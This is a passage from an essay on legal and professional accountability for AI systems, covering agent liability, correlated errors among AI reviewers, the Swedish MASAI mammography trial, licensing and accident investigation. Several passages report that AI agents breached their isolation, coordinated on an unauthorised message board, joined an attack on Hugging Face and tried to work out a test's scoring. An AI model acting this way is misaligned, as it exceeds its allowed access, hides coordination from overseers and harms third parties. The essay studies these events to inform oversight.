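Daniel Gervais and John Nay had argued similarly in *Science* in 2023, suggesting that giving AI agents a legal form would create an entity that could face legal action. Weinstock would treat agents that nobody can trace to a human somewhat like corporations, and insurance pools or public funds would pay the victims.

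Arresting a ship works because there is only one of it, it is worth a lot, and somebody wants it back. None of this may be true of an agent. Its software can run in a thousand copies, and seizing one leaves the other 999 running. It may also have very little money. If an agent with $50,000 does $5 million of damage, the victim recovers 1% of the loss. That is better than nothing if there is nobody else to sue. But if the law treated the agent as the only defendant, any developer could set up an agent with little money, let it take the risks, and avoid paying the other $4.95 million. Sanctions on the agent should therefore add to the claims against the people behind it and never replace them.

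When an agent's developer is known, a sanction on the agent falls mostly on the developer. After the July attack, OpenAI voluntarily quarantined the model that had done most of the damage, which is about as close as anyone has come to arresting an AI agent. A court or regulator with the power to order a quarantine could impose a penalty that a rich company would notice, since replacing a leading model costs far more than most fines.

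### What legislators have done

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants in civil cases from using the defence that an AI system caused the alleged harm autonomously. The law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system. If Air Canada had been sued in California under this law, it could not have defended itself by arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

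A claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong, because the law doesn't itself make anyone liable. Nor does it affect whether a prosecutor can prove intent. Defendants can still bring evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault. In a Californian lawsuit, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agents had acted on their own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen that they would attack another company, and it could point to weaknesses in Hugging Face's own security.

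These two arguments are hard to separate, because "the system acted autonomously" and "nobody could have predicted what the system would do" mean nearly the same thing, and Matthias based his responsibility gap on the second. Courts will have to stop defendants from reintroducing the forbidden argument as a claim about foreseeability. They could do that by asking, as Hilbert proposes, whether the developer could foresee this kind of harm rather than this particular attack. OpenAI would then have trouble denying foreseeability, because it has itself reported that a team noticed agents on the internet in late May.

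Congress has moved more slowly. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced an AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It has the same January 2027 deadline as the RISE Act. Senator Mark Warner formally introduced a similarly named bill, the AI AGENT Act, on the day OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Warner cited the attack when he presented his bill. But its full title, the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, suggests it is more about disputes like Amazon's than about agents that break into computer systems.

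Legislators could make breaches like these a crime without attributing intent to the software. Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors do not have to show that the directors wanted the bribe paid. A similar offence for AI agents would punish a developer for failing to contain and monitor them, the failure OpenAI admits, unless the developer could prove that its precautions were adequate. Hugging Face could then report such a breach as a crime.

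## Whether peer review, licensing and accident investigation carry over

Professions handle most errors outside court, through peer review, licensing and accident investigations. These processes were designed for people, and some suit software better than others.

### What a second reader adds

Suppose two radiologists each miss 5% of lung tumours. If their misses are independent, the second also misses 5% of the tumours the first missed, so together they miss only 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). That is 25 tumours in 10,000, compared with 500 for one radiologist.

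In practice, a tumour that is hard for one radiologist to see is usually hard for the next. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that the second reader misses 60% of what the first one missed. Then 3% get past both. The second reader is as accurate as before, but her help is worth much less:

| Share of the first reader's misses that the second also misses | Tumours that get past both, per 10,000 |
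|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 25 |
| 20% | 100 |
| 60% | 300 |
| 100% (the same software run twice) | 500 |

Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both readers always fail on the same cases. If each reader misses a share *p* of the tumours and their errors have a correlation of *r*, both miss a share *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). When *p* is 5%, the 60% in the table corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58.

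Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that independence is a relation between two reviewers, so it can't be established by examining only one of them. Engineering standards for checking software call for a checker with separate staff, management and funding. Two companies could meet all these conditions and still share the same blind spots because they license the same AI model. Using a different vendor only partly solves this, because vendors train their models on much of the same public material.

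### How often AI systems share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

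This 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is a different quantity from the invented 60% above, and a hospital can't use it to estimate how often a second model would catch the first one's mistakes. But when both models are wrong, they often won't disagree, so nobody will get the warning that a disagreement might have given.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a later measurement that is closer to what the hospital needs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better, in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Judging answers is a different task from reading scans, but the invented figure was evidently plausible.

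The same research converts a panel of correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones by dividing the number of judges, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*. For the three models above, that gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine somewhat older models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators, so some of these errors are debatable.

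Professional tasks show a similar pattern. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult cases from real patients, and all seven failed 11 of them. On one hip X-ray, every system missed a second fracture. The benchmark deliberately uses unusual cases, so the systems would do better on ordinary patients, but doctors often want a second opinion because a case is unusual.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but that is of little use to a lawyer who doesn't know which one to believe.

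Human colleagues also share errors, though perhaps fewer than AI systems do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three older models' forecasting errors, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If radiologists' errors are also weakly correlated, replacing two radiologists with two AI systems would increase shared errors by more than the systems' individual error rates suggest.

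### When a second system still helps

A second opinion is less valuable when errors are correlated, but it can still be worth having. In an experiment published in 1986 by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers separately wrote a program to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would have. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and ran 48 of the agents' programs on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected from independent errors.

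Even so, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote failed only 131 times on average, while single programs failed 387 times. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. Voting probably helped because most of these failures came from a few recurring bugs, and many groups had at most one program with a given bug. In the test on Colombian law, however, most of the models often chose the same wrong option.

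AI reviewers can also differ a good deal if their developers build them differently. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), ten systems looked for errors planted in astrophysics papers, and the correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. For citation and numerical errors, two of the best systems found almost unrelated sets, with a correlation of about 0.04, so an editor would gain a lot by using both.

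Adding weaker reviewers can make a panel more independent without making its vote more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A hospital might do better to let the weaker system raise objections and have a competent person decide whether they are right.

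Ghanem thinks that very different kinds of checks, such as mathematical proofs or rule-based tools, can restore independence for the faults they cover. A database of court decisions provides such a check for invented citations. No such tool exists for a faint shadow on a lung scan, so the second reader has to be a person or another learned system.

### Measuring the overlap

Hospitals could measure how far their doctors' errors overlap with an AI system's. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that a hospital record its doctors' diagnoses before they see the AI's, run the AI on the same cases, and compare both with the correct diagnosis. They give an invented example with 1,000 cases:

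| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 845 | 60 |
| Doctor wrong | 80 | 15 |

Doctors are wrong in 95 cases and the AI in 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases, but both are wrong in 15, or 2.1 times as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might refuse any system with a ratio above 1.2.

That seems too strict. The AI in the example was right in 80 of the 95 cases that doctors got wrong, a better record than many human colleagues would have. The threshold is also hard to meet. Chance makes the ratio so uncertain that, by their own calculation, a pair whose errors really were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A hospital would learn more by giving the same cases to a second doctor and comparing how many errors get past two doctors with how many get past a doctor and the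 AI.

The audit is a good idea, particularly because it keeps the doctor's answer and the AI's apart. Doctors who see the AI's answer first tend to follow it, and an AI that sees the doctor's answer first can also be influenced, which makes it a poor second opinion. Amoei and colleagues cite the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which an AI that answered after the doctor repeated all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases. When it answered first, it listed the same diagnoses in only 3%.

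As far as Amoei and colleagues know, no one has published this kind of comparison for a language model on a hospital's own cases. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* reports a similar comparison for breast imaging software, based on 454 cancers in women who had previously had cancer in the other breast. Radiologists had missed 211 of these cancers on the mammogram, and the software missed 145 of those (69%). If its errors had been independent of the radiologists' errors, it would have missed about 85. These were hard cases, many of which doctors found only with ultrasound or other methods, so the overlap may be smaller in ordinary screening.

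The software found 66 cancers that radiologists had missed on the mammogram, while radiologists found 38 that it had missed. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* looked at 26 cancers that only people or only AI had caught. The cancers AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, and those people missed had a median size of 21 mm. People and software therefore have partly different weaknesses, which a hospital wants in a pair of readers.

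### The Swedish mammography trial

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could make much of the second reading unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

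In the AI group, software gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10, which radiologists could see from the start. A radiologist read each woman's images, and a second radiologist also read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. For the riskier images, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to look at the images before turning on the marks.

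The researchers then waited to see which women were diagnosed with breast cancer after a clear result, before their next screening or within two years. Doctors call these interval cancers. They include tumours that the readers missed and others that grew quickly after the screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the results in January 2026.

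| | Reading with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In a breast cancer screening trial, radiologists using AI support did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The difference in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, could be chance. The trial's main aim was to establish that the AI group's interval cancer rate was not more than 20% higher than the other group's. It succeeded, since the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer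 screening*, many Swedish regions have already begun to use the method.

MASAI is the best evidence that a form of peer review can carry over, although the radiologist's errors were probably far from independent of the software's. She knew the software's score before she looked, and the research team wanted it to influence her, so that she would search harder when the risk was high and raise fewer false alarms when it was low. The arrangement still did at least as well as two radiologists, who also share many of each other's errors. A hospital therefore needs an arrangement that misses fewer cancers than its current one, even if the second reader isn't perfectly independent.

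The trial cannot separate the effects of the scores, the marks, and concentrating second readings on the riskiest images. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, tested a simpler change. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist and an AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a plausible range from no difference to 9% more.

MASAI used one company's software and one make of mammography machine, in a country whose radiologists recall relatively few women. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). The trial also offers little support to the hospital in the chest scan case, which sent a patient home without a radiologist looking at his images.

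### Licensing an AI system

Peer review assumes that both reviewers are qualified. Some doctors and lawyers have proposed licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors, with an examination, a period of supervised practice, limits on the work it could do, and a board that could withdraw the licence. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if the state and the federal drug regulator both authorised it.

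Utah has tried something similar in a pilot with the company Doctronic, announced in January 2026. Doctronic's AI system renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Under the terms announced at the time, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system handles that class alone. The company also has malpractice insurance that covers the system.

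The review period resembles a new doctor's probation. It should catch common errors, but 250 cases are too few to rule out rare ones. If doctors find no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, because a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making none in 250 cases. Over 100,000 renewals, that rate would mean 1,200 serious errors. A new doctor's clean record over 250 cases leaves the same uncertainty, but she won't handle 100,000 renewals in a year.

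Renewals are a sensible place to start, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. The main danger is that something has changed, such as the patient's kidney function or another prescription. Those changes may be uncommon in the first 250 cases, so the state could add invented patients whose circumstances should make the system refuse. It could also keep checking a sample of cases after the review period ends.

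The insurance makes an injured patient more likely to be paid. It does not settle what counts as an error, because malpractice insurance ordinarily pays when the insured party is legally liable. A court hearing a claim about a bad renewal would still have to choose between the standards discussed earlier. An insurer does have a reason to examine the system's record before setting a price, and some hospitals examine such records less closely.

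A medical licence can cover a doctor for years, even as her knowledge, employer and patients change, because a board can assume that she will remain recognisably the same doctor and will know when to ask for help. A licence for software would have to be narrower. It should specify the version, the task and the kind of patient, and it should lapse if the developer makes a substantial change. Such a licence would closely resemble the approval that regulators already give to medical devices. The most useful additions from professional licensing would be supervised first cases and a continuing right to withdraw permission.

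### Suspending and retraining software

When a medical board suspends a radiologist, her patients go to a colleague and other hospitals are unaffected. If a regulator suspended an AI system that reads scans in 500 hospitals, all 500 would lose it at once. Those that had cut their radiology staff might be unable to read their scans, so the regulator would be under pressure to leave a faulty system running. Hospitals could reduce that pressure by keeping enough radiologists, or a different system, to cover the most urgent work.

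A short suspension might make a radiologist more careful when she returns, but the software would be unchanged after a suspension unless the developer had modified it.

Correcting errors works better with AI systems than with human professionals, since one update can reach every hospital that uses the software, while no profession has been able to correct all its members at once.

The same update can also spread a new mistake everywhere the system is used. A learned system uses the same internal settings for many kinds of image, so changing them to improve its detection of small tumours may make it worse at something else. Developers can check for this by running the new version on old cases, but the check covers only the cases they thought to keep.

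An update can even improve the software and make it a worse colleague. Suppose that radiologists miss 50 of 1,000 tumours, and that each scan gets a reading from a radiologist and from the software:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours the software misses | 60 | 40 |
| Tumours that both miss | 10 | 20 |

The new version misses a third fewer tumours than the old one, but twice as many patients go home with a tumour that nobody noticed, because the tumours it still misses are more often ones that radiologists also find difficult. Amoei and colleagues call this "complementarity drift". They propose that hospitals repeat their audit after any major update and that named people have the power to pause the system. They admit that repeated audits will be hardest where developers update often, which is probably the case for most language models.

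A developer could release each update to a few hospitals first and compare the results with those from the old version, though this gives up some of the advantage of correcting every copy at once. If a fault is dangerous, it may be better to send a simple fix immediately, such as a rule that refers all scans of a certain type to a radiologist, and to test the retrained software more slowly.

### Investigating without blame

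Correcting an error well depends on diagnosing its cause. Hospitals discuss errors at case conferences, mainly to work out how to avoid the next one. Aviation goes further, because international rules make preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and exclude apportioning blame or liability. Investigators recover the flight recorders, interview the crew, examine the wreckage and send recommendations to airlines and manufacturers.

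This approach depends on people being willing to talk. Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States can also report their own mistakes through a confidential system run by NASA. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The authorities give up some penalties and in return hear about errors that caused no accident and left no trace.

Software needs no such promise, because an inquiry poses no threat to it. Investigators can also experiment on it, for example by enlarging the missed tumour slightly in the scan, or removing from the image a rib that partly hides it, and seeing when the output changes. But the engineers who chose the training data and the managers who skipped the local trial may still have a good deal to lose by being candid.

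The Hugging Face breach led to an early attempt at an outside inquiry into AI agents. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August 2026. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked. The agents left a more complete record of their communications than investigators could expect from human conspirators.

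METR investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The agents' messages can show what they wrote to one another and in what order, but not necessarily why they acted as they did. The messages also can't show why OpenAI's staff resumed testing after earlier warnings. Investigators would need internal emails and interviews to find that out. An aviation authority can usually demand these, but a private research group has no power to do so.

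### What records an inquiry needs

An inquiry into the missed tumour would need, at a minimum:

- the scan exactly as the software received it
- the version of the software and its settings, including the cut-off score
- the score and the output
- what the staff saw, when they saw it, and what they did
- any changes to the software since, together with the test results for each version.

The developer must also keep a working copy of the old version. Otherwise, nobody can rerun the scan, and the hospital and the developer can each blame the other for the error.

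Records of AI agents are harder to keep, because several companies' agents may be sending one another instructions. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, point out that the logs companies keep today are meant for finding bugs and don't prove who wrote an entry, what order the entries came in, or whether any have been removed. Once money is at stake, the parties will argue about the logs instead of the accident. Software that reads such logs to find which agent caused a failure is not yet much help. The best methods in one benchmark identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time.

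In Du and Chen's proposed system, each agent digitally signs every message and cites the earlier messages it acted on. The system seals the messages in batches that all the parties can check, so anyone can detect a later change. After an accident, an investigator removes a suspect message and runs the events again. If the harm no longer happens, the message was a cause. The system also separates breaking a rule from causing harm, because an agent may break a rule without affecting the outcome.

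An investigator can rerun an incident exactly only with the same model and settings, and only if the conditions can be reproduced. If the model runs on its developer's servers, as most leading models do, the investigator may have to repeat the events many times and report how often the harm recurs. Du and Chen have tested their system on simulated incidents and purpose-built AI pipelines, where they knew the right answer, but it has not yet been challenged in a lawsuit.

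Their system also assumes that agents influence one another only through the channel it records. OpenAI's agents communicated through a board that was not supposed to exist. Investigators read it afterwards, but an official record of only the approved channel would have left out the most important evidence. So companies also need to record which files, websites and computers their agents touch.

### Candour and liability

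The records that help investigators also help lawyers. Suppose the hospital's manager tells an inquiry, "We knew it missed small tumours, but the waiting list was long and we skipped the trial." Other hospitals could learn from this, but it would help the patient's lawyer even more, so the hospital's own lawyer will advise the manager to say as little as possible. Fear of being sued can also discourage a developer from looking for faults.

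The law already protects candour to some extent. American courts cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use much of the factual information its investigators collect. Most American states also keep hospitals' peer review discussions at least partly out of malpractice cases. Without such protection, doctors would probably speak less freely about one another's mistakes.

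When peer review is confidential, the patient has to prove his case without the discussion that might explain it, and he may never learn why the hospital sent him home. This confidentiality is easier to defend when he can get the same facts in another way. If a radiologist read the scan, he can show it to another radiologist, but if software read it, he also needs access to the software. A developer that could keep its test results secret by calling them part of a safety review would have an almost complete defence.

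A better rule would protect what people say to the inquiry and leave the underlying records open to the patient. The manager could speak freely about the skipped trial, but the hospital would have to disclose that no trial took place. The patient's expert could rerun the scan on the preserved version of the software. He would have to reach his own conclusions and could not read the investigators' report to the jury.

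The rule would still discourage some candour, since a lawyer can learn from a frank remark which records to ask for. Companies also have more to lose than an individual pilot, and are less likely to volunteer bad news in return for a promise of leniency. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach weeks after OpenAI did. Companies should therefore be required to report that an accident happened, with protection only for the explanations that follow. A company that hides an accident or destroys its records should lose that protection.
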